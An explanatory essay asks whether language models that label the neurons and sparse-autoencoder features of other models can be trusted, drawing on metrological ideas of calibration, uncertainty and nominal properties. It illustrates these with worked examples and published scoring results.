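# Can an Uncalibrated Model Reliably Interpret Another Model?

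## How one model interprets another, and what calibration means

Automated interpretability is the use of one neural network to describe what the internal parts of another respond to. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using millions or billions of numbers that it acquires in training. No programmer writes its rules, so the people who build one can run it without knowing how it reaches a given output. Most work in the field concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which are hard to describe because they have so many parts. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, trace the current method to 2023, when researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model.

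Nobody is going to read that many by hand. But giving the job to a second model raises the question of how its readings relate to the truth, and how anyone can know. Metrologists, who study measurement, ask this of every instrument, and they answer it by testing the instrument on objects whose values they already know. Models that interpret other models mostly lack such objects. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the features under study come with no ground-truth explanations, so researchers have no external reference to check a description against.

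### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then computes new numbers from the old ones. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. They change with every text, unlike the weights, which stay the same after training.

A neuron is roughly one position in such a list. Feldhus and Kopf define it more exactly as one of the intermediate dimensions of a layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, and they count a neuron as active when its value is positive. Many neurons are active on several things with no evident connection, a property researchers call polysemanticity. This makes them harder to describe than a neuron that is active only on the names of rivers. The usual explanation is superposition, in which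 the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons, so any one neuron takes part in many concepts.

The most common tool for undoing the mixture is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, which it learns in training. In the version that Kim and colleagues set out, an activation vector x goes in and an encoder computes

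f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

where W_enc and b_enc are learned numbers and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. Each entry of f gives the strength of one feature. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector as

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

which is a weighted sum: every feature has its own fixed direction, and contributes in proportion to its strength. Training pushes for a close match between x̂ and x while also pushing for few nonzero entries in f, and the two aims pull against each other. A typical SAE has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, of which fewer than 1% are active on a given input. The hope is that each one stands for a single concept.

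Researchers may need SAEs less than this account suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Describing the pieces is the same problem either way, and "unit" here means whatever piece a researcher chooses: a neuron, an SAE feature, an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) or something else.

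### From a unit to a graded label

The basic pipeline has three roles. The subject model is the network under study. The explainer is a model that receives inputs on which a unit of the subject model is active and writes a label, a short description in ordinary language. The scorer is a model that receives the label, without the activations, and uses it to predict where the unit will be active in other text. The label scores higher when these predictions are closer to the unit's actual activations. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, describes OpenAI's version, in which GPT-4 was both explainer and scorer. "Interpreter" is a broader term for any model that describes or draws another model's internals, including a newer kind that turns an activation vector directly into text.

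In an invented example, feature 5,021 of an SAE on a small language model is active on any mention of a length of time, and most strongly in recipes. A researcher runs a large collection of text through the subject model, records the feature's activation on every token, and selects the excerpts where it is highest. These are "simmer for twenty minutes", "leave the dough for two hours" and "bake for forty minutes". The explainer receives these excerpts and labels the feature "cooking times in recipes". The researcher then gives the scorer that label and six new excerpts.

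| Fresh excerpt | Actual activation | Scorer's prediction | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "roast the peppers for half an hour" | 8.2 | active | yes |
| "steep the tea for four minutes" | 7.9 | active | yes |
| "the ferry takes ninety minutes" | 3.6 | inactive | no |
| "heat the oven to 200 degrees" | 0 | active | no |
| "the minister resigned" | 0 | inactive | yes |
| "she bought a blue bicycle" | 0 | inactive | yes |

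The score is four out of six, and the two mistakes are unrelated. The ferry mistake came from the explainer, which saw only kitchen examples and wrote too narrow a label. The oven mistake came from the scorer. The label was fine, since a temperature is not a time, but the scorer applied it to recipes in general. We can identify these causes because the example includes the rule for feature 5,021. A real feature comes with no rule, so a researcher who sees a score of 4/6 cannot tell whether to distrust the explainer, the scorer, or the SAE that produced the feature. Kim and colleagues criticize current metrics for combining different kinds of failure into one number.

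The model that writes a label may also test it, or a different model may do so. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one model writes a label, typically 10 to 20 tokens long, and then predicts activations from it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two models from different companies, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, which each write labels and test the other's. This guards against a model favouring its own wording, but it adds no check from outside the models. The explainer can also work from images. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) starts from an existing approach in which the explainer receives the images that most strongly activate a vision model's feature.

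### What it takes to calibrate an instrument

Metrologists take their definitions from the International Vocabulary of Metrology, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains. Its third edition defines calibration as an operation in two steps. The first step, done under specified conditions, relates the known values of measurement standards to the instrument's readings of them, including the uncertainties in both. The second uses this information to establish "a relation for obtaining a measurement result from an ...", where an indication is the instrument's reading.

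Suppose a laboratory calibrates a thermometer using three water baths that better instruments have measured at 10.0, 50.0 and 90.0 °C. The first step is to compare the thermometer's readings with these known temperatures. It reads 10.4, 51.2 and 92.0 °C, so it is too high by 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0 degrees, and the error grows linearly with temperature. The second step is to draw a line through the three errors, which gives a correction for every reading in between. If the thermometer later reads 61.4 °C in a vat of unknown temperature, the line gives an error of 1.4 degrees, so the corrected value is 60.0 °C.

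The corrected value still needs an uncertainty, which the vocabulary defines as a parameter, often a standard deviation, that describes the spread of the values one could attribute to the thing measured, given the information used. Suppose the bath temperatures are uncertain by 0.05 °C, repeated readings scatter by 0.10 °C, and the fitted line adds another 0.05 °C. If the three are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the result is 60.0 °C with a standard uncertainty of about 0.12 °C. Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) stress in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* that a measurement reported without its uncertainty is incomplete. In 2025, some metrologists supported and others opposed a new definition of uncertainty as the doubt that remains after a measurement. The vocabulary's draft fourth edition keeps the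 old definition, according to the minutes of the JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026).

This procedure did not change the thermometer, which still runs high. The full text of the vocabulary, also published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), warns against confusing calibration with adjustment, and the same distinction applies to interpreters. An engineer who trains an explainer until its labels score better has adjusted it, but can only find out how often the labels are right by testing it on cases where the answer is known.

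Calibration also applies only "under specified conditions." We learn little about how a thermometer behaves in an oven by calibrating it in water, and the calibration may not last. Adel and colleagues give the example of thermocouples, which measure temperature through a voltage and degrade in high heat, so their readings drift by an unknown amount. The National Physical Laboratory in Britain, where they work, developed a thermocouple containing a small metal ingot that melts at a known temperature, which provides a reference point for recalibrating the device. Although an explainer's weights do not wear out, its calibration could become useless when companies replace models, or when researchers change prompts or move on to new subject models.

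The "better instruments" that measured the laboratory's bath temperatures need calibrating too. The JCGM's entry *2.41 metrological traceability* defines traceability as the property of a measurement result that is tied to a reference through a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which adds to the uncertainty. For the thermometer, the chain might run from the vat to the laboratory's reference thermometer, then to a national institute, and then to the International Temperature Scale of 1990, the agreed framework for realising the kelvin. A note to the entry adds that traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose or that there are no mistakes.

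The interpretability pipeline is also a chain, in that each model's output feeds the next, but its links are not calibrations. Grading an explainer with an unchecked scorer is like testing a kitchen thermometer against another one from the same shop. At least one is wrong if they disagree, but both may read too high even if they agree.

### Accuracy, error and calibrated probabilities

Accuracy is closeness to the true value. A cheap, uncalibrated thermometer may happen to show 60.0 °C in water at exactly 60.0 °C, but its owner can't say how accurate it is. The calibrated thermometer above gives less accurate raw readings but is more useful. Machine-learning researchers use "accuracy" to mean the percentage of answers that are correct. In metrology, accuracy is a quality without a numerical value, and according to an annotation to the JCGM's entry *2.13 measurement accuracy*, no established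 method exists for giving it one. Metrologists quantify error and uncertainty instead.

Error is the measured value minus a reference value, and the vocabulary divides it in two:

- Systematic error stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats the measurement.
- Random error varies unpredictably from one repetition to the next.

Two more terms describe how closely repeated measurements agree:

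- Repeatability is agreement under the same conditions: same procedure, operator, instrument and place, within a short time.
- Reproducibility is agreement when the place, the operator and the instrument change.

Averaging many readings reduces random error but not systematic error. If an explainer labelled feature 5,021 "cooking times in recipes" ten times out of ten, its labelling would be highly repeatable, but the label would still be too narrow.

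Then there is the sense of "calibration" that most people in machine learning have in mind, which concerns probabilities. Thompson and Desai (2026), in *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*, describe a well-calibrated classifier as one whose stated confidence matches the observed proportion of correct predictions. Of the claims it makes with 80% confidence, 80% are true. A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. One sorts N predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence, conf, and the proportion correct, acc, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

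ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

For example, an explainer might give 90% confidence to 100 labels, of which 80 are right, and 60% confidence to another 100, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap weighted by group size, is 0.05.

This is useful, but it differs from metrological calibration. An explainer that gets half its labels right and reports 50% confidence every time has an ECE of zero, yet its user can't learn from those scores which labels are wrong or how they are wrong. Metrological calibration would establish how the labels differ from correct ones, for example whether they are too narrow, for which kinds of unit, how often, and how uncertain that frequency is. Both kinds of calibration require cases with known correct labels, because without them a researcher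 can't check whether 80 of 100 labels given 80% confidence are right, or measure how the labels err.

### Which uses need calibration

Some uses of an interpreter don't require all this. For example, some researchers use labels as a source of hypotheses. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* describes work in which an SAE feature labeled "mentions issues related to food safety" predicted lower restaurant ratings. A wrong label here would waste only an afternoon, because a researcher can check it without an interpreter by reading the reviews, marking the ones that mention food safety, and comparing the ratings.

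A thermometer that reads 1.2 degrees high will still show which of two baths is warmer, provided it reads equally high in both. Choosing between two SAEs by their average label scores relies on a similar assumption, that the explainer and the scorer err to the same degree on each. This may be true, but it needs evidence.

The need is greatest where no later step checks the labels. Kim and colleagues mention safety auditing as one reason researchers inspect SAE features. Suppose an auditor searches the labels of 262,144 features for anything to do with deceiving users, finds nothing, and reports without further checks that the model has no such feature. The report is only as reliable as the explainer's ability to label such a feature correctly when there is one. An auditor who doesn't know how often the explainer misses can't tell whether the feature is absent or mislabeled.

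The question, then, is which uses of an interpreter need calibration and what could provide it. By analogy with the thermometer, calibration would require units whose correct labels are known independently of the interpreter, a record of what the interpreter produces for them, and a stated uncertainty for its labels on everything else. The analogy is imperfect because the thermometer's error was a subtraction, 61.4 minus 60.0, and we can't subtract "lengths of time" from "cooking times in recipes". Metrologists have begun to address results that are not quantities, and the draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) has a new chapter on what it calls nominal properties. But even a nominal property needs a reference value, and for a unit in a neural network that means deciding what a correct label would be.

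## What a correct label would be

A coin that isn't quite round might measure 20.02 mm across in one direction and 19.98 mm in another. Better calipers can't settle which figure is its diameter, because "the diameter" doesn't specify a direction. Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that comes from an incomplete description of what is being measured. Better calibration can't reduce it, but a more complete description can, such as "the average diameter over all directions".

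The standard for correctness is much less clear for a label than for a coin toss. "This unit detects X" doesn't specify which inputs count as X, how active the unit must be, or whether it must be active on every X, only on X, or both. It also doesn't specify whether X triggers the unit or results from it. Two researchers who differ on any of these points can study the same unit with the same data, and each can correctly reject the other's label by their own definition.

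### What "this unit detects X" leaves open

A label needs a stated range of inputs. Feature 5,021, the invented feature for lengths of time, would look like a detector of cooking times to anyone who tested it only on cookbooks, because nothing in a cookbook would contradict that label. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes real cases in BERT, an early language model. Neurons in BERT seemed to encode one simple concept in one collection of text and something different in another, partly because each collection covers a narrow range of possible English sentences.

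The cut-off matters just as much. Suppose a collection contains 40 excerpts that mention a length of time. Ten are from recipes, and feature 5,021 activates between 7 and 9 on them. The other 30 are about ferries, films and prison sentences, and the feature activates between 2 and 4 on those. It is zero on everything else.

| What counts as active | Label | Matching excerpts on which the feature is active | Active excerpts that match the label |
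|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | "lengths of time" | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Above 0 | "cooking times in recipes" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 40 |
| Above 5 | "lengths of time" | 10 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| Above 5 | "cooking times in recipes" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The correct label is "lengths of time" if the cut-off is 0 and the narrower "cooking times in recipes" if it is 5. Neither researcher has made a mistake, even though their labels disagree on every ferry example.

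Real neurons show the same pattern. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a language-model neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on other voyages, steam engines and the technology of the period. Whether "the Titanic" is the right label depends on how weak an activation the label has to cover.

The last two columns of the table separate sufficiency from necessity. X is sufficient if the unit is active whenever X appears, and necessary if the unit is active only when X appears. Which one matters depends on the use. An engineer who wants to detect X needs the unit to catch every case, but may tolerate some false alarms. If the engineer instead plans to delete the unit to remove X from the model, they need to know what else the deletion will remove.

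All of this concerns what triggers a unit, but a unit also affects what the model does next. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons in both respects. Even the most confident labels had high error rates as accounts of when a neuron was active, and when they intervened on the neurons, they found little or no sign of the causal role that the labels implied. Both models are old, so the error rates are out of date, but the distinction between what triggers a unit and what it affects still matters. For example, some of the Titanic neuron's activations looked unrelated to ships until Cammarata noticed that the next word was often "boat". The analysis tool had missed this because it considered only the preceding text.

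### Four measures in place of one score

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores a label in four ways instead of choosing one meaning of "correct". It uses a language model, usually GPT-4o mini, to write test texts and to judge whether a text contains the concept the label names.

- Clarity is whether the label is precise enough to write from. The evaluating model writes texts to fit the label, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on these with its activations on randomly chosen natural texts.
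- Responsiveness is the same comparison on natural texts alone. The evaluating model rates each one 0, 1 or 2, for a concept that is absent, partly present or clearly present, and the researchers discard the 1s.
- Purity is whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept. It uses the same rated texts.
- Faithfulness is whether changing the unit's activation makes the subject model write more about the concept.

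Clarity and responsiveness share a formula,

G = |2p − 1|

where p comes from pairing every text that has the concept with every text that lacks it, and is the proportion of pairs in which the text with the concept has the higher activation. If p is 0.9, the score is 0.8, and if p is 0.5, no better than a coin toss, the score is 0. A p of 0.1 also gives 0.8, so a neuron whose activation reliably falls when the concept appears gets full credit.

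Purity is the average precision,

AP = Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) · p_j

which one finds by sorting the texts by activation and lowering the cut-off step by step. At step j, r_j is the proportion of all concept texts that are above the cut-off, and p_j is the proportion of texts above it that contain the concept. If there are two concept texts, ranked first and third, purity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. Because the formula covers every cut-off, nobody has to pick one.

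For faithfulness, the subject model continues random texts while the researchers scale the unit's activation by various factors:

Faithfulness = max(max(R) − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

R lists, for each factor, the proportion of continuations that contain the concept, and R₀ is the proportion when the unit is set to zero. A rise from 5% to 24% would give 0.19/0.95, or 0.20.

Puri and colleagues applied these measures to 1,000 randomly chosen features at a time. The table gives average scores for three ways of labelling features of an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia is a website that hosts labels for public models.

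| Source of the label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active excerpts, with Puri and colleagues' prompts | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Most active excerpts, from Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Output words that the feature promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Labels from output words have the highest faithfulness and the lowest clarity, so the scores show the gap between what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. This fits the findings of Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Puri and colleagues. Labels based on the excerpts that most activate a feature often failed to reflect its influence on the output, and combining excerpts with output words gave more accurate labels.

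A label can score well on one measure and poorly on another. For neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Puri and colleagues found that the tenth of labels that best predicted activations under the usual scoring method were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. The label "belt", given to a feature that is active on the expression "under someone's belt", scored well on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity, because a model asked to write about belts rarely produces that idiom. Labels were also less clear for SAEs with more features, with average clarity falling from 0.57 at about 16,000 features to 0.46 at about 65,000. The researchers suspect that more specific features need more precise wording than the explainer finds.

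Faithfulness was low everywhere, and only about 0.01 to 0.03 for ordinary neurons in Gemma 2. The neurons may still have effects, because the measure cannot detect a neuron that suppresses a concept, and a decrease is hard to observe when the concept is already rare.

The evaluating model is a further weak point, since Puri and colleagues compared candidates for that job with GPT-4o and not with known answers. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating as GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o had rated as lacking the concept, 79% of those with a clear case of it, and only 45% of those with a partial case. GPT-4o rated more texts as partial cases (24,766) than as clear ones (19,716). Responsiveness and purity exclude the partial cases, which are the texts on which it is hardest to decide what the label covers. Excluding them makes the scores cleaner but leaves the uncertainty about what the label covers.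 Puri and colleagues accept that treating a concept as either present or absent is a simplification.

### A label is a class, not a size

Unlike these four measures, the label itself is not a number. "Lengths of time" has no magnitude or unit, so adding "plus or minus 10%" to it would be meaningless. As with blood groups or fish species, two labels can be compared only by whether they are the same. Metrologists call this a nominal property.

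Mari argues in *Toward a harmonized treatment of nominal properties in metrology* (2017) that evaluating a nominal property, such as shape, shares most features of measurement. Measurement is usually understood to be experimental, publicly trustworthy, and quantitative. Determining the shape of a rod isn't quantitative, but it has the other two features. A laboratory can keep a standard cylinder and a standard cone, compare the rod with each, and report which one it matches and how uncertain the match is.

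But the laboratory also has to state its list of possible shapes, because "cylinder" is more informative when the options also included "cone", "sphere" and "cube" than when they were only "cylinder" and "other". A length of 0.123 m needs no such list, since the alternatives are all the other multiples of a metre. An explainer that writes free text has no list of possible labels. Whether "lengths of time" is the best label for feature 5,021 may depend on whether "cooking times" was an option.

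In place of a plus-or-minus interval, Mari suggests a probability for each class, with Shannon entropy as a measure of spread:

H = −Σ f(v) log₂ f(v)

Here f(v) is the probability of class v. For a rod that is a cylinder with probability 0.7, a cone with 0.2 and something else with 0.1, H is about 1.16 bits. H would be 0 if the result were certain and 2.32 if all five classes were equally likely.

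Mari belongs to the working group that maintains the metrology vocabulary, though the paper gives a personal view. The group's new chapter for the fourth edition takes a similar approach. JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2023), the second committee draft, defines finding the class of a nominal property as an examination and includes counterparts to most measurement terms, such as examination calibration and examination traceability. An examination standard is a reference of known class, such as a certified halibut powder for laboratories that identify fish by DNA.

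One of the draft's examples of calibration is a camera system with a neural network that identifies written characters, so metrologists already treat networks as instruments. However, the draft's definition of examination calibration includes giving the system its ability to name classes. For a network, that sounds a lot like training, which blurs the line between calibration and adjustment.

JCGM's *Template for comments and convener's observations* (2023) lists objections to the chapter in an earlier draft. Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, argued that examination fell outside metrology as then defined, so a whole chapter was unjustified. Another commenter wanted to delete the chapter because, with a broader definition of "quantity", examination would simply be measurement. The working group replied that broadening the definition would contradict a century of usage, and that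 the JCGM had asked for more coverage of nominal properties. The chemists' union IUPAC complained that terms had been invented without consensus, although many of them came from a clinical vocabulary that IUPAC had helped to publish.

The chapter remains, but the fourth edition does not appear to be out yet. In January 2026 the JCGM agreed to send a final draft to its member organizations for a six-month vote, and in March the BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, recorded that the draft had gone out. The ISO/IEC ballot closed on July 14. As of early December, neither a result nor a publication notice seems to be public, so the third edition remains current. The voting draft drops a 2023 proposal to define metrology as the science of both measurement and examination.

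The drafts differ on how to express doubt about a class. The 2023 version used examination reliability, the probability that the class found matches the reference class. The 2026 version replaces this with examination uncertainty, using the definition from the clinical vocabulary. IUPAC's *examination uncertainty* entry defines it as the fraction of results that differ from the reference value. If one examination in ten gives the wrong class, the uncertainty is 0.1.

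If an explainer labels feature 5,021 "cooking times in recipes" ten times out of ten, its examination uncertainty is 1 when the reference label is "lengths of time". If the researchers set the cut-off at 5, the reference label becomes "cooking times in recipes" and the uncertainty is 0. The formula is easy to apply, but only after someone has decided what the label is about.

It also counts every wrong answer equally, so "cooking times in recipes" would be as wrong as "French verbs". A laboratory can soften this with a comment. In an example from IUPAC, a urine sample contains *E. coli* with 20% uncertainty, and the laboratory can add that the likely alternatives are *Salmonella* and *Shigella*. Labels have a more serious problem, which is that "same or different" may not have a stable answer. "Lengths of time" is close to "cooking times", which is close to "cooking instructions", but "lengths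 of time" and "cooking instructions" are different. Mari recognizes that similarity can fail to carry over in this way but, lacking a better general solution, assumes that it does not fail. That assumption is reasonable for blood groups, but for free-text labels it is probably the weakest point of the comparison with nominal properties. Fixing it would mean making explainers choose from an agreed list.

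### Whether a unit has one job

So far, feature 5,021 has had a single theme, and the difficulty has been deciding what that theme includes. A unit that responds to two unrelated things is harder to label. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The label "cat faces" would leave out the cars, and any single concept broad enough to cover both would include many things the neuron doesn't respond to, so the only correct label would be a list. Puri and colleagues accept several unrelated topics in one unit if the description covers them all.

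Researchers dispute how often this happens. If superposition is the rule, most neurons should be mixtures of unrelated concepts, and early results seemed to fit that prediction. According to Cammarata, who started OpenAI's automated interpretability project, it found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, even by its most generous measure. In the same year, Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. Puri and colleagues also found mixtures in a more recent model, Gemma-2-2b. Purity was 0.43 in layer 12 and 0.61 in layer 20, and the 50 features they inspected by hand from layer 12 were highly polysemantic.

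Cammarata now thinks that the field, Cammarata included, misread the evidence. The original demonstration of superposition was a 2019 circuit in the image model InceptionV1, in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata finds no later neurons that recover the car feature from this combination, although the idea was that they would. When Cammarata trained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, the proportion of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. For the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggest that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A neuron may therefore need two labels even if each of its poles has only one main job.

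The InceptionV1 result is the stronger evidence, because only the architecture changed. It shows that having too few neurons did not make mixed neurons unavoidable in that model. The language-model figures depend on judgement, and Cammarata acknowledges that they change with the cut-off for weak activations and with what one counts as "one thing". The same choices therefore determine both whether a label is correct and how many neurons can have a correct label. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) separately reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This alone does not show that a neuron has only one job, since it could contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another.

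Even if Cammarata is right, short labels won't always work. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new things related to what it already detects. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Each step makes sense given the one before. The label "the letters iy" wouldn't fit the full phrase, and "home improvement" would leave out the spelling the neuron started from, so a correct label would have to include both and explain how one led to the other.

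## How the explainer produces a label or a picture

In the standard method, the explainer receives a few dozen short excerpts with some of the words marked, and writes a sentence about what they have in common. It never examines the unit directly. A researcher has already chosen the text, the excerpts, the marking and the instructions, and any of these choices can lead to a wrong label. Pictures of what a unit responds to, which are more common for image models, have a similar weakness, because they depend on the method used to draw them as well as on the unit.

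### The first large run

The method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). In this OpenAI project, GPT-4 was both explainer and scorer for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 predicted a neuron's activations from its label, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Most of the labels scored poorly. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, with a label that scored at least 0.8. Even that score meant only that, by GPT-4's estimate, the label covered most of what the neuron did when it was most active. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. Larger explainers scored higher on average, and scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Leo Gao, a member of the team, was the first to notice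 that the labels were too broad, and researchers still complain about this.

If Cammarata's later view of neurons is right and applies to a model as old as GPT-2 XL, much of the trouble came from the labelling or the scoring.

### Choosing the text

A unit that is never active in the collected text can't get a label, because there are no examples to show the explainer. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens from a public training collection through Gemma 2 9B, in pieces of 256 tokens, and recorded the activations of SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer. On average, 15% of a layer's features, or almost 20,000, were never active. Another 15% were active 200 times or fewer.

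Most of the silent features were not dead. The share of features that were never active fell to 1% when the researchers used a collection closer to the SAE's own training data, and to 5% when they used longer pieces of text, of 1,024 tokens. So whether a feature gets a label depends partly on the choice of corpus. The auditor from the earlier example, who searches labels for anything about deceiving users, could miss a feature that is active only in unusual situations, because an ordinary sample of web text may not contain any.

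The label also depends on the length of the excerpts. Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer 32 tokens at a time, about two lines of print, and did not expect this to work for features that depend on longer passages. In excerpts this short, a feature that tracks whether a speaker has contradicted something on an earlier page would look like a feature for whatever words were nearby.

### The strongest excerpts or a spread

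The original approach uses only the strongest excerpts, so the explainer labelled feature 5,021, the invented feature for lengths of time, "cooking times in recipes". Ten chosen at random from the feature's 40 excerpts would include seven or eight about ferries, films and prison sentences.

Paulo and colleagues found a real feature that behaves like this. From the excerpts that activated it most strongly, the explainer produced a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Excerpts from the whole range of activations also contained "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character, and the explainer added these to the label. A scorer using the broader label to predict which excerpts activated the feature was 93% accurate, compared with 74% for the narrower label.

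A spread of excerpts can also hide a pattern. Another feature's strongest excerpts were plainly about food, often leftovers, and a label along those lines was 89% accurate. Given excerpts from the whole range, the explainer missed the pattern and wrote a label about words near prepositions and articles, which was 54% accurate, barely better than guessing.

The choice made only a small difference on average across more than 500 features. The table gives median scores for three tests. In the fuzzing test, the scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked. In the detection test, it judges whether a whole excerpt activates the feature. The embedding test measures how similar the label is in meaning to excerpts. On all three tests, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

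| Excerpts shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each level of activation | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The strongest excerpts rank last on two tests and first on the third, so even the ranking depends on the score used. The averages also hide large errors in opposite directions, as with the buffers and the food. A researcher who uses the same method to label every feature will get some of them badly wrong, and can't tell which ones from the medians.

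In a project from the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a research mentoring programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a feature's strongest activations often look clean, but the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of all activations, are different and much noisier. A label written from the strongest excerpts may therefore describe less than 2% of the feature's activity.

Random sampling can miss rare second meanings. If 2% of a feature's excerpts have a second meaning, a random sample of 40 has about a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of missing it, and a sample of ten has an 82% chance. More excerpts would reduce this risk, but they do little to improve the usual scores. Paulo and colleagues saw median detection rise from 0.71 with 10 excerpts to 0.74 with 40, then fall to 0.73 with 60. Omitting a second meaning from the label hardly affects the score if that meaning appears in only 2% of the test excerpts.

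### From excerpts to a sentence

The explainer's prompt in this pipeline marks the active tokens with double angle brackets and lists their activations after each excerpt. It asks for a short description of the common pattern and includes the instruction "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." That is good advice if the feature has one meaning, but if it has two, the explainer must either leave one out or find a phrase vague enough to cover both. The prompt also allows the explainer to leave out uninformative examples, and an excerpt with a second meaning could easily look uninformative.

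Some labels are so broad that they exclude almost nothing. The explainer labeled one feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 9B as proper and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas or concepts, which covers most nouns. With this label, the scorer got 68% on detection and 56% on fuzzing.

One way to detect a label like this is to have a language model write new texts from the label alone, then check whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao et al., 2026) did this for labels from Neuronpedia, using two layers in each of three subject models. Only 16% to 38% of the texts activated the feature when they were written from the site's default labels, which GPT-4o mini had produced. Labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, at 19% to 56%. One default label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text about an HTML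 button fitted this label but gave an activation of zero, because the feature responds to one programming language, Dart.

The test behind these figures comes from *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which counts a text as a success only if it reaches half the highest activation among the feature's top ten excerpts, so the figures are not the proportion of correct labels. For feature 5,021, the cut-off would be about 4.5, and a text about a ninety-minute ferry would fail even though "lengths of time" describes it correctly. A low score can also come from the feature rather than the label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used no labels and instead had language models write texts resembling a feature's own activating excerpts. Many features that looked easy to interpret often failed to activate on these texts, even though human judges confirmed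 that the texts were similar to the excerpts. The problem was worse in SAEs with more features. No short label could predict such a feature well unless it happened to name what distinguishes the texts that activate the feature from those that don't.

The explainer also has to guess, because any set of 40 excerpts fits many possible rules, and a language model will tend to choose one that people commonly write about. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a feature that is active on tokens ending in "u", which the explainer labelled "short substrings". Another feature responds to nouns related to television, but the explainer attributed its activity to the preposition "on". The first error is understandable in a model that reads tokens instead of letters. In the second, the explainer seems to have confused the marked words with their neighbours.

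Expectations are more dangerous when the researcher shares them. Someone looking for reasoning features who finds one that is active on step-by-step solutions will naturally label it "reasoning", even though it may only be tracking phrases that appear in those solutions. The excerpts alone can't show which of the two the feature tracks, because the phrases and the reasoning appear in them together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found that SAEs can favour simple cues that occur alongside reasoning, and recommends that researchers try to falsify such labels before relying on them.

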